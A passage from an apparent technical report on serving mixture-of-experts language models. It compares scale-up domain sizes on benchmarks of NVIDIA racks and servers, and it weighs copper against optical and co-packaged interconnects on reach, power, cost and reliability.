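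In prefill, the chips take all the tokens of a prompt through the model together, one layer at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has four steps:

1. The chips compute attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, and update the KV cache. If several chips share this work, they combine their partial results.
2. A router picks experts for each token, and the chips send the token's data to wherever those experts are (the dispatch).
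3. Each chip runs its experts on the tokens that have arrived.
4. The chips send the results back (the combine), and the next layer can begin.

Chips wait for data after the dispatch and the combine. They also wait for the slowest chip in the group. If many tokens go to the same expert, the chip that holds it finishes late. Good software shortens the wait by starting on the first tokens to arrive while others are in transit.

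Prefill produces the first token of the answer, so users experience it as the time to first token. Decode repeats the four steps for every further token. Each pass handles only one token per user, or a few if the software guesses ahead and checks its guesses. DeepSeek R1 has about 60 expert layers, so one pass involves about 120 exchanges in a row. A user who receives 125 tokens per second gets one every 8 ms. If the software doesn't guess ahead, each exchange and the computing that goes with it must fit into about 67 microseconds.

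Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, an arrangement called disaggregation. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* explains that bursts of prefill would otherwise keep interrupting decode. Disaggregation adds a transfer, because the KV cache has to move from the prefill chips to the decode chips.

### Wide expert parallelism

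Wide expert parallelism spreads a model's experts over many chips, so each chip holds only a few. According to *InferenceX v2*, a SemiAnalysis article from February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all combine it with disaggregation in production.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 GB at four bits each, and it sends each token to six of 384 experts. The table assumes that the experts account for all 800 GB and that each chip has 288 GB of memory, reads it at 8 TB/s, and serves 64 users.

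| Chips sharing the experts | Experts per chip | Weights per chip | Memory left over | Time to read the weights | Tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 200 GB | 88 GB | 25 ms | 4 |
| 8 | 48 | 100 GB | 188 GB | 12.5 ms | 8 |
| 16 | 24 | 50 GB | 238 GB | 6.3 ms | 16 |
| 32 | 12 | 25 GB | 263 GB | 3.1 ms | 32 |
| 64 | 6 | 12.5 GB | 276 GB | 1.6 ms | 64 |

A wider group leaves each chip more memory for users' KV caches, so the chip can serve more users or longer conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from more users, so the chip does more useful work each time it reads that expert's weights. Each doubling of the group adds less of both benefits. Going from four chips to eight frees 100 GB per chip, while going from 32 to 64 frees only 12.5 GB.

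In return, the chips have to exchange data at every expert layer. If DeepSeek R1 runs on 32 chips with 64 tokens each, using the same number formats as in the training example, each chip exchanges about 10 MB per layer. Over NVLink at 900 GB/s, the exchanges for all 60 layers take 0.7 ms. If the 32 chips are in four eight-chip servers, three quarters of the data has to cross network cards at 50 GB/s, and the total rises to almost 10 ms. That is more than the 8 ms available per token when serving a user at 125 tokens per second. Speculative decoding allows more time per pass, and software can overlap some of the exchange with arithmetic, but little spare time remains.

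### Reading the trade-off curve

Operators choose how many requests to process together in a batch. Larger batches produce more tokens per second from each chip but slow down each user. If operators plot tokens per second per user against tokens per second per chip and keep only the best settings, the curve falls from left to right. In one case from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising user speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

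A link's benefit at a given user speed is the ratio of the two systems' output per chip at that speed, read from two such curves. Comparing the two peaks is misleading, because each system may reach its peak at a different user speed.

SemiAnalysis draws these curves for many systems in InferenceX, its open-source benchmark. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, from May 2026, is the fairest comparison of domain sizes because both systems used the same serving software, four-bit precision and disaggregation. The GB200 rack has a domain of 72 chips, and the B200 servers have domains of eight. Prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens each.

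| Tokens per second per user | GB200 NVL72, tokens per second per chip | B200 servers, tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 |
| 225 | 262 | 241 | 1.09 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The large domain helps most at intermediate speeds per user. At low speeds, there is enough time to overlap the exchanges between chips with computation, or narrow expert groups are sufficient. The 15% advantage at 25 tokens per second is little more than the GB200's 11% higher rated arithmetic speed. At high speeds, batches are so small that spreading the experts over many chips brings little benefit. The best settings on the NVL72 spread the experts over four chips at the lowest speeds, 32 at intermediate speeds and eight at the highest, so none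 used all 72 chips.

The peak ratio of 4.39 is less certain than it looks because it relies on interpolation between GB200 measurements at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user. Near those points, the ratios are about 1.7 and 2.3.

A company that wants one number for its own service has to weight the curve by the share of tokens it sells at each speed. Suppose it sells half of its tokens at 45 tokens per second and half at 100. To produce a million tokens per second in total, it would need about 114 GB200s or 210 B200s, 1.85 times as many. The faster half accounts for most of the difference because fast tokens take far more chips to produce.

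### Other comparisons of NVL72 and eight-chip servers

SemiAnalysis also compares chips of the same generation, the GB300 in NVL72 racks and the B300 in eight-chip servers. The test replays coding-agent sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro at four-bit precision. The NVL72 delivered 4.1 times as many tokens per chip as the eight-chip servers when each user received 90 tokens per second, 2.9 times as many at 155 and 1.5 times as many at 220.

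These ratios probably overstate the link's value. On the same workload at 96 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis shows older B200 servers producing 42,233 tokens per second per chip and newer B300 servers only 19,653. The hardware can't explain that gap, so the B300's software was probably poorly tuned. SemiAnalysis shows the GB300 rack producing 2.4 times as much per chip as the B200 servers at 96 tokens per second per user, 13% less at 159 and 15% more at 222. The rack's output also differs threefold between the two comparisons at nearly the same user speed, presumably because they use different test runs. For disaggregated systems, SemiAnalysis divides some figures by only the prefill or decode chips, which can make those systems look better than they are.

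Tests of Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, show how the choice of baseline matters. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the GB200 rack's peak output per chip is 3.13 times the B200's at four-bit precision. But only the rack used disaggregation, and it reached its peak with a decode group of eight chips, which would fit in an ordinary server. A later SemiAnalysis comparison, which also covers newer versions of the model, puts the rack's advantage at 2.4 times at 64 tokens per second per user and finds the two systems about equal at 103.

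Eight-chip servers can be cheaper or faster than racks when users want very fast answers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists $1.41 for B300 servers, $2.10 for the GB300 rack and $5.92 for the GB200 rack. At such speeds, software can matter more than the link. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode process into one continuous job, reached 340 tokens per second for a single user of the GLM-5 model on an eight-chip B200 server, compared with the benchmark's previous best of 181 on a GB300 NVL72. TileRT handles only one request at a time, so it makes poor use of the chips.

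Serving can also improve greatly without a larger scale-up domain. The GB300 and GB200 racks have identical links, but the GB300 has 50% more memory and faster four-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the output per chip on the GB300 when serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mainly because the extra memory allowed larger prefill batches. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports 5.4 times the output per megawatt for early Vera Rubin racks, which have faster links but still 72 chips.

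### Lightmatter's prefill study

The InferenceX tests stop at 72 chips. For larger domains, the main evidence on prefill is *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, September 2026), a simulation study from Lightmatter. It covers three mixture-of-experts models with 190 billion, 840 billion and 13 trillion parameters. Each copper system is paired with an optical one that has the same chips, four times the scale-up bandwidth and domains of up to 1,152 chips.

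The table gives the gains for the middle model, a slightly enlarged DeepSeek R1, on B300 chips at four-bit precision. Each entry is the best ratio of copper to optical prefill time that the researchers found for that prompt length and number of chips.

| Prompt length in tokens | 16 chips | 72 chips | 288 chips | 576 chips | 1,152 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
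| 8,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 | – | – | – |
| 128,000 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 2.9 | – | – |
| 1 million | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

For prompts of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, all the chips fit in one copper rack, so the whole gain comes from bandwidth. These cases use batches of hundreds or thousands of prompts, which suits offline work such as indexing documents but not live chat. Long prompts need so much arithmetic per token that a faster link hardly matters until the job needs more chips than one rack holds. The gains vary little with model size and more with the chip. On Rubin, the gain for a prompt of 128,000 tokens on 288 chips is up to 5.8 times, because faster arithmetic makes communication a larger share of the time.

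The large gains at 288 chips and above depend on a poor way of using the copper racks. With 64 prompts of 128,000 tokens, one copper rack spends 56 seconds on arithmetic and 20 on communication. When the same job runs across four racks, arithmetic falls to 14 seconds but communication rises to 36, because much of the traffic has to leave the racks. The optical domain needs only two seconds for communication. But an operator could instead give each copper rack 16 of the prompts, with no traffic between racks. By the study's figures, each rack would then finish in about 19 seconds, against 17 for the optical domain. This cuts the advantage from 2.9 times to about 1.15. The remaining advantage doesn't come from domain size, since four separate 72-chip domains with the faster optical links would take only about 15 seconds.

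The largest optical advantages in the study, more than eightfold, shrink in the same way. They come from running eight prompts of a million tokens each on 1,152 chips of a speculative future design whose native domain has 576 chips. Splitting the prompts between two native domains, four in each, would reduce the optical advantage to about 1.3 times.

The case for large domains is stronger for million-token prompts on today's racks. One such prompt would take about 55 seconds on a single copper rack of B300s, while the 1,152-chip optical domain handles eight at once in 27.5 seconds. Output per chip is about the same, but each user waits half as long. Better software might also remove some of that difference. The researchers simulated tensor, expert and context parallelism, but an operator could also pipeline the model across racks, which sends far less data. And their copper system overlaps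 only about three of its 39 seconds of communication with computation.

Many long prompts also need less prefill than their length suggests, because agents resend the same history at every turn and the system can reuse the KV cache for it. In SemiAnalysis's coding-agent workload, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply a median of 99.2% of the input. A typical request may therefore contain only about a thousand new tokens. The first request of a session still needs full prefill.

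Madhavan and colleagues also simulated a live service with small batches, using six eight-chip groups for prefill and one 24-chip group for decode. Quadrupling the bandwidth cut the slowest 1% of waits for a first token by 12% to 20% but raised total output by only 1% to 4%. The decode group was already full, so time per token in the slowest cases rose by 77% to 110%. These results are biased in favor of optics because the simulation leaves out the cost of optics and any extra delay.

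### Optical circuit switching for decode

In *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching for Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (November 2026), Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues studied decode in a domain of 576 accelerators. Most of the researchers work for Salience Labs, a British company that develops optical switches, and some work for NVIDIA. They observe that decode repeats the same pattern of exchanges for every token. Expert routing changes how much data each pair of chips sends, but not which pairs may need to communicate. An optical circuit switch is too slow to change its connections during each token, but with a fixed pattern the operator can set them once, when deploying the model.

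Their worked example is a model with five trillion parameters on 512 chips. Each token requires 513 exchanges, most of them tiny. For a single user, three of the four exchanges in each layer carry at most 4 KB, which takes about two nanoseconds to send at Vera Rubin's NVLink speed. If starting an exchange takes a microsecond, the 513 exchanges add half a millisecond per token, however fast the link is. The researchers therefore extend the communication cost model from the training section:

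**time ≈ hλ + v/(pR)**

Here *h* is the number of stages in an exchange, λ the delay per stage, *v* the data volume, *p* the number of parallel links and *R* the speed of each. Each chip has a limited number of ports, and a designer can use a spare one for a shortcut, which lowers *h*, or for a second link on an existing route, which raises *p*. Small messages benefit more from shortcuts.

In the simulations, all-optical switching raised tokens per second per user by up to 65% and energy efficiency by up to 119%. The electronic network in the comparison had a 4:1 bottleneck between its layers of switches, so one with a smaller bottleneck would narrow the gap. All the networks in the study connect 576 chips, so it gives no estimate of how much a domain of 576 adds over one of 72. Storing the model's weights would not require the larger domain, because five trillion parameters at half a byte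 each take up 2.5 TB and one Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of memory.

### Serving without a large NVLink domain

DeepSeek showed that wide expert parallelism can work without a large scale-up domain. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3 describes decode groups of 320 H800 chips in 40 eight-chip servers. Most chips held a single expert, and the expert traffic crossed InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues estimated that communication would limit such a system to about 67 tokens per second per user, compared with a theoretical limit of about 1,200 with an NVL72's bandwidth. This fits the InferenceX results reasonably well, since the NVL72 has only a small advantage over eight-chip servers up to about 60 tokens per second. Without large domains, a company could still serve large models efficiently, but mainly at moderate speeds.

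NVIDIA's Groq-based racks are another kind of counter-evidence, because they serve the users who get the fastest output, yet have no NVLink between their chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. However, the model is small, and the figure comes from a private test system, while the rivals' figures come from public services.

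Each Groq chip has only 500 MB of memory, all of it very fast and on-chip. Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, while the Groq chips run the experts. Data travels between the GPUs and the Groq chips over Ethernet for every token. The Groq chips connect to each other through their own links, at about 2.5 TB/s per chip counting both directions. The compiler schedules each transfer in advance, so chips don't lose time to unpredictable delays. NVIDIA says NVLink's high bandwidth suits prefill and attention, which have large batches, but that small variations in timing start to dominate when experts run on small batches.

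These racks weaken the case that serving needs NVLink, but they still depend heavily on scale-up links of some kind. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need eight racks, or about 2,000 chips. The racks' links run at 112 Gb/s per lane, half the speed of current NVLink lanes, so they do less to advance link technology. That may change, since Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect the chip after next to support NVLink.

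### Google's separate chips for training and serving

Google has separate chips for training and serving, but both can do either kind of work. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat says the company anticipated several years ago that demand for serving would rise.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Pre-training | Serving and post-training |
| Largest scale-up domain | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips |
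| Layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip, as quoted | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Peak four-bit arithmetic | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops |
| Bandwidth per petaflop | 1.5 Tb/s | 1.9 Tb/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |

Google's serving chip, the TPU 8i, has as much scale-up bandwidth as Google's training chip, and 25% more per unit of arithmetic. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* notes that Google doubled the bandwidth of both chips over the previous generation and made its serving domain 4.5 times larger. If serving had little use for fast links, Google could have saved money by giving the 8i slower ones.

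Gupta and Mugazambi describe the 8i's domain as using copper inside groups of 32 chips and optics only between the groups. Google says the 8i has 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor, but that gain includes the effects of changes to memory and arithmetic as well as to the network. The size of a domain is only an upper limit on the size of a job, since an operator can run many models, or many copies of one model, in the same domain.

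### How large a domain serving would justify

Serving easily justifies scale-up domains of eight chips. The largest models don't fit on one chip, and eight-chip servers are competitive for serving users at both slow and very fast speeds.

A 72-GPU domain is worth its cost for services in the middle of the speed range. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 in an NVL72 costs 13% more per hour than a B200 in a server. On DeepSeek R1, the rack's cost per token is only 6% lower than the server's at 60 tokens per second per user, but about half the server's at 100. Demand for serving would probably keep racks of this size in production if frontier training stopped, as long as many customers wanted fast answers from large models.

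Domains of 576 chips are much harder to justify on serving alone. Most of the memory benefit of spreading experts arrives by 32 chips, and a model with 384 experts can't put a different whole expert on each of 576 chips. Much larger models with more experts could change this. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, argue that serving and longer reasoning make larger domains critical. They cite the large gains from expanding domains from eight chips to 72, but those gains may not continue at the same rate. For now, Patel, Xie and Nishball expect NVIDIA to build its NVL576 only in low volume, for testing.

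Google connects 1,152 chips in its TPU 8i system, so one large company finds links at that scale worthwhile, though partly for post-training. For serving alone, the best case for connecting more chips is a customer who sends million-token prompts and will pay to halve the wait. That market exists but is probably too small at present to support a new generation of links across the industry. A direct test would run the same model on one NVL576 and on eight separate NVL72s, and compare output per chip at the same user speed and time to first token.

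## How to tell where copper ends and optics pays

A domain of 576 accelerators fills several racks, and copper can't carry a signal between those racks at the speed of today's NVLink. Physics determines copper's reach fairly precisely, but it is harder to tell when optics is worth using, because that depends on energy, price, repairs and how much useful work a larger domain adds.

### Why copper's reach shrinks

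A link has many lanes, and each copper lane is a pair of wires. At the edge of the chip, a circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) gathers data from many slow internal wires and sends it out as one fast stream. A second SerDes reverses this at the other end. The fastest lanes in wide use carry about 200 Gb/s. They use four voltage levels, so each pulse carries two bits and a lane sends about 100 billion pulses per second.

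Copper loses more of a signal at higher frequencies and over longer distances. A loss of 10 decibels (dB) leaves a tenth of the signal's power, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. A SerDes can recover a signal only up to a certain total loss, so a signal that loses twice as many decibels per metre reaches half as far. Using six or eight voltage levels would keep the frequency down, but the levels would be closer together, so noise would cause more errors.

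Copper can connect the chips in one rack today, and perhaps in two adjacent racks, but at the next lane speed it may not span even one rack. In *光向芯片靠拢*, 龙 quotes the chip maker Broadcom's estimate that a passive copper cable reaches about 4 metres at 100 Gb/s per lane and 2 metres at 200 Gb/s. Patel and colleagues also give 2 metres as the limit at 200 Gb/s, but Bernadskiy and colleagues put it at about 1 metre, as does Alavirad (2026) in *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric*, a set of slides from the computer maker Dell. At 448 Gb/s, the next step, Bernadskiy and colleagues expect a reach of tens of centimetres.

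Engineers can postpone this in several ways. Active copper cables contain small analogue amplifiers, which extend the reach at 200 Gb/s to 3 or 4 metres and use about half a watt per lane, according to Alavirad. At 14.4 Tb/s, or 72 lanes, that adds 36 W per accelerator. Co-packaged copper starts the cable at the chip package, so the signal avoids the circuit board, where it would lose much of its strength. Patel and colleagues think this could make 448 Gb/s lanes workable inside a rack. For Rubin, NVIDIA kept the lane speed and sent data in both directions over the same wires at once. This doubled the bandwidth per wire, but NVIDIA can't repeat the gain because the wires now carry data both ways.

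The number of wires is also a problem, because every accelerator connects to every switch. Alavirad counts 5,184 wire pairs in a Blackwell NVL72. Doubling both the number of accelerators and the lanes on each would need 20,736 pairs, and a domain of 512 accelerators with 128 lanes each would need 131,072. An optical version needs as many fibres as copper needs wire pairs if each fibre carries one signal, but fibres are much thinner and lighter.

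### The edge of the chip

A chip's arithmetic capacity grows with its area, but its links have to leave through its edge. Doubling the length and width of a package quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Memory also takes up much of that edge. In the layout Bernadskiy and colleagues describe, memory stacks fill two sides of the package and leave the other two for links.

NVIDIA has had little room to add lanes, so it has increased NVLink's bandwidth mostly by making each lane faster. Patel and colleagues calculate that bandwidth grew more than elevenfold over the first five generations, with lane speed rising tenfold and the number of lanes rising only from 32 to 36. If lanes stop getting faster, this source of growth ends, even for links short enough for copper.

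Optics could ease the bandwidth limit at the chip's edge because the electrical signal would travel only millimetres, which lets a chip use many slow wires instead of a few fast ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that Blackwell moves about 0.4 Tb/s per millimetre of edge, and that the best wide interfaces move about 10 Tb/s but reach less than two millimetres. The fibres then become the tighter limit. About eight fit in a millimetre, so at 200 Gb/s each they carry 1.6 Tb/s. Sending eight colours of light through each fibre would raise that to 12.8 Tb/s.

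Current co-packaged products don't offer more bandwidth per millimetre. Patel and colleagues say the optical converters in NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switch provide no more than a conventional switch with pluggable transceivers. NVIDIA and Broadcom still use SerDes in their designs, partly so that the same chip also works with copper.

### The power sum

Multiplying a link's energy in picojoules per bit (pJ/bit) by its speed in Tb/s gives its power in watts:

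- 14.4 Tb/s × 5 pJ/bit = 72 W
- 14.4 Tb/s × 20 pJ/bit = 288 W

Bernadskiy and colleagues use the lower figure for passive copper and roughly the higher one for pluggable optics. They argue that optics at 20 pJ/bit would take too much power from the accelerators to allow higher scale-up bandwidth.

Both results cover only one end of each link, and the switch at the other end needs as much power again. The Blackwell rack's 72 accelerators send 518 Tb/s in total over NVLink, so pluggable optics using 20 pJ/bit at each end would draw 20.7 kW. That is close to NVIDIA's 2024 figure of 20 kW out of a 120 kW budget. At Vera Rubin's bandwidth the same optics would need about 41 kW, compared with 10 kW for optics that use 5 pJ/bit at each end.

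### From the chip to the fibre

With a pluggable transceiver, data takes these steps:

1. The SerDes on the accelerator or switch sends it as a series of voltage levels.
2. The signal crosses 15 to 30 cm of package, circuit board and connectors to the front panel. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss at up to 22 dB, which leaves less than 1% of the power.
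3. A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module cleans up the signal and corrects its timing. It can use about half of the module's power.
4. A driver strengthens the signal and passes it to a modulator, which varies the brightness of laser light.
5. The light travels through the fibre to a second module. A detector turns it back into an electrical signal, another DSP cleans it up, and the receiving SerDes takes it in.

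CPO moves the converter, called an optical engine, into the chip's package. This shortens the electrical path to a few centimetres or less, and NVIDIA puts the loss at about 4 dB, which leaves 40% of the power. The signal is then clean enough to drive the modulator without a DSP, and the SerDes can be simpler. An engine usually consists of an electronic chip and an optical chip. TSMC, the chip manufacturer, stacks and bonds them for NVIDIA in a process called COUPE.

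Modulators come in two main types. A Mach-Zehnder modulator splits the light between two paths and uses a voltage to slow it in one of them. When the two beams meet again, they reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the voltage. This type tolerates temperature changes and works at high speeds, but it takes up about 12,000 square micrometres. A micro-ring modulator is a tiny loop beside the light's path that draws in light of one colour, and a voltage changes which colour it draws in. It takes up at most 225 square micrometres, needs little power, and makes it easy to send several colours through one fibre.

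However, rings are 10 to 100 times more sensitive to temperature. Patel and colleagues calculate that a 2 °C change is enough to push a ring out of tune, so each ring, sitting beside a hot switch chip, needs a heater and a control circuit. NVIDIA chose rings. Broadcom used Mach-Zehnder modulators in its Bailly switch but plans to adopt TSMC's process, which favours rings.

Lasers fail more often than most other parts and wear out faster in heat. Most designs therefore keep them in replaceable modules at the front of the switch, and fibres carry steady light from there to the engines. Each connection loses some light, so the lasers have to be more powerful. In an interview with SEMI, Vikas Gupta of the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries says the industry also wants to move lasers closer to the chip, which would reduce those losses but expose the lasers to more heat.

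### Pluggable, linear, near-packaged and co-packaged optics

Buyers can also choose a design that falls between a conventional module and full CPO. Linear pluggable optics (LPO) keeps the module at the front panel but removes its DSP, so the SerDes on the chip does all the signal correction. Near-packaged optics (NPO) puts the optical engine in a socket on a board right beside the chip's package.

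The table's energy figures come from Bernadskiy and colleagues and include the SerDes. The loss figures come from an industry example that 龙 cites, which is for slower lanes of 112 Gb/s.

| Design | Energy | Electrical loss | Repair of a failed engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable with DSP | 21 pJ/bit | 22–24 dB | Swap the module at the front |
| LPO | 13 pJ/bit | 22–24 dB | Swap the module at the front |
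| NPO | – | about 13 dB | Open the system and swap the engine |
| CPO | 12 pJ/bit | about 10 dB | Often replace the switch |

CPO hardly beats LPO in this table, although vendors claim much larger savings. NVIDIA gives 9 W per connection for CPO and 30 W for a pluggable. Patel and colleagues estimate 4 to 5 W per 800 Gb/s for CPO and 16 to 17 W for a pluggable, a saving of 73%. Most of the disagreement comes from the SerDes. Bernadskiy and colleagues put CPO at 7 pJ/bit and a pluggable at 16 when the SerDes is excluded, a saving of 56%. Adding 5 pJ/bit to each for the SerDes reduces the saving to 43%. To save more, a chip designer has to replace the long-distance SerDes with a simpler one, but the chip would then no longer work with ordinary copper cables. Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate 4.3 pJ/bit for Lightmatter's own design, which uses simpler SerDes and places the optics directly under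 the chip.

According to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025), Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the network company Arista and a prominent critic of CPO, argues that LPO uses about as little power as CPO in the current generation of modules, so buyers have no reason to accept CPO's complexity. LPO's weakness is that every path from a switch chip to the front panel has a different length and loss. To address this, Bechtolsheim proposes cables that bypass the circuit board, while Alavirad suggests starting with network cards, which have one short path, and keeping DSPs in the switch.

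Arista has also introduced a larger, denser module called XPO, with built-in liquid cooling. According to DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026), XPO could reach mass production in 2027, ahead of CPO, but it doesn't remove the limits on electrical signals. That makes XPO a stronger rival to CPO in scale-out networks than in scale-up domains, which need about nine times the bandwidth per accelerator.

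### More ports, fewer layers

Optics also affects how many layers of switches a cluster needs. If each switch has *k* ports, a network with *L* layers can connect

**2(*k*/2)^*L* hosts**

without a bottleneck. For two layers this gives the *k*²/2 from the first section: each lower switch uses half its ports for hosts and half for upper switches, and each upper switch can reach *k* lower switches.

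| Ports per switch | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 144 | 144 | 10,368 | 746,496 |
| 512 | 512 | 131,072 | 33.6 million |

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs three layers of 128-port switches but two layers of 512-port switches. Each layer adds one link per host, with a converter at both ends, so going from three layers to two removes a third of the converters. It also shortens the longest path from five switches to three.

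NVIDIA's SN6800 switch has 512 ports of 800 Gb/s, although each of its four switch chips could serve only 128 such ports. Inside the box, fibres split every port into four lanes of 200 Gb/s and send one lane to each chip, so every chip connects to all 512 ports. CPO makes this wiring compact, but ports can be split across chips without it. NVIDIA's Quantum switch with pluggable optics does this for its 144 ports, and operators can split ports with external cables, so CPO doesn't account for all the savings from removing a switch layer.

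### One switch layer or a torus

With NVIDIA's single layer of switches, a scale-up domain can't have more accelerators than each switch has ports. Bernadskiy and colleagues prefer this layout for mixture-of-experts models because it gives every pair of chips full bandwidth.

The torus in Google's training system needs no packet switches and can connect far more chips than any switch has ports. Because each chip connects only to its neighbours, the torus suits ring all-reduce better than expert traffic. In the 8 × 8 × 16 torus from the first section, a message to a random chip takes an average of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 hops, so it uses capacity on eight links, compared with two links through a switch layer.

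The layout also affects how much optics a domain needs. If a rack holds a 4 × 4 × 4 block of a torus, its 64 chips have 384 link ends. Only the 96 on the outside of the block lead to other racks, so the other three quarters can stay on copper. In a switch layer that serves several racks, Alavirad finds that nearly all connections have to be optical. The switched layout NVIDIA prefers would therefore create far more demand for CPO than Google's torus would for the same number of chips and links. Patel and colleagues also describe Google as the large cloud company most hesitant about CPO, because of reliability concerns.

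### What CPO saves in scale-out networks

Scale-out networks already use optics for most links, so CPO replaces one kind of optics with another. Patel and colleagues estimate the effect on a cluster of GB300 NVL72 racks:

| Change from pluggables with DSPs | Network power | Cluster power | Network cost | Cluster cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, three layers | −23% | −2% | −31% | −3% |
| CPO, two layers | −48% | −4% | −46% | −7% |

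The savings for the whole cluster are small because the network accounts for only about 9% of the cluster's power and roughly 15% of its cost. Cutting network cost by 31% would lower the cluster's cost by nearly 5%, so the 3% figure may be slightly low. LPO alone would cut network power by 16%, about two thirds of what CPO saves with three layers.

Buyers also don't get all of CPO's savings on parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers for one 115 Tb/s switch cost $35,000 to $40,000, compared with $72,000 for generic transceivers. If the switch vendor adds its usual 60% margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000. Buyers can no longer make many transceiver makers compete for their orders, either.

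In the formula for effective cluster performance, a 2% to 4% power saving allows about 2% to 4% more accelerators on the same electricity supply. CPO could also improve availability. Patel and colleagues say that a cluster with close to a million pluggable links can have dozens of interruptions a day, and CPO has fewer parts and connections that can fail. But without scale-out CPO, a cluster would lose only a few per cent of its performance.

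### When optics pays in a scale-up domain

In scale-up, optics permits a domain that copper can't connect at all. The fair comparison is between one large optical domain and several separate copper racks with the same number of accelerators. Optics pays if

**the gain in useful output > the extra cost of optics ÷ the cost of the system without it.**

Rough prices show how demanding this is. Replacing all of Rubin's NVLink copper would take 28.8 Tb/s of optics per accelerator, with 14.4 at the accelerator and 14.4 at the switches. At the prices Patel and colleagues use, 18 pluggable modules of 1.6 Tb/s would cost $18,000 and use about 590 W. CPO engines would use about 160 W and cost $9,000 to $10,000 before the vendor's margin, or at least $20,000 with it.

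Suppose an accelerator and its share of the rest of the system cost $60,000. Spending $20,000 per accelerator on optics pays only if the larger domain raises output by more than a third. At $9,500, the threshold falls to 16%. Power raises both thresholds somewhat. For serving, the corrected gain in Lightmatter's prefill study was about 15%, and it came from faster links rather than a larger domain. Separate copper racks could also share that job. At these prices, serving alone rarely justifies an all-optical domain. Training a model with many small experts has a better chance, but the estimates for training come mostly from a company that sells optics.

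The threshold will fall if engines become cheaper with volume, or if builders keep copper inside each rack and use optics only between racks. Patel and colleagues are more optimistic and call scale-up the "killer application" for CPO. Drew Alduino of Meta expects copper to become difficult to use beyond 144 accelerators and optics to become likely above 256, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026).

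Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 accelerators through pluggable optical modules, which shows that a large optical domain doesn't require CPO. Its total bandwidth is just over a petabit per second, or roughly 2.6 Tb/s per accelerator. That is less than a fifth of the 14.4 Tb/s on NVIDIA's Rubin, so each accelerator's share of the optics uses far less power than it would at Rubin's bandwidth. A company with enough electricity can therefore make up for slower chips by connecting more of them in one domain with ordinary modules. CPO becomes important when a builder wants both a large domain and very high bandwidth per chip.

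### Meta's reliability study

A technician can replace a pluggable module in seconds, but a failed optical engine inside a switch may take the whole switch out of service. To find out how often this happens, Meta tested 15 of Broadcom's 51.2 Tb/s Bailly switches in a laboratory. It measured the results in port-hours, each equal to one 400 Gb/s port running for an hour. Each switch has the equivalent of 128 such ports, so 15 switches accumulate 1,920 port-hours every hour.

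Broadcom (2025) announced that the switches had run for a million port-hours without a link flap (a brief loss of connection) and called the technology production-proven. That is only about 23 days of operation per switch. A million hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the mean time between failures is more than about 350,000 hours. Meta's ordinary transceivers average about 550,000, so this first result didn't show that CPO was more reliable.

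The longer run is better evidence. Meta extended the test to 15 million port-hours over about 325 days, and Patel and colleagues report a mean time between failures of 2.6 million hours, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggables. The links had no uncorrectable errors in the first 4 million port-hours. The mean implies only about six failures, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.8 million hours, but even the lower end is better than Meta's range for pluggables. Converge Digest reports that Meta ran pluggables alongside for only two million hours, which would produce two to four failures at the usual rates.

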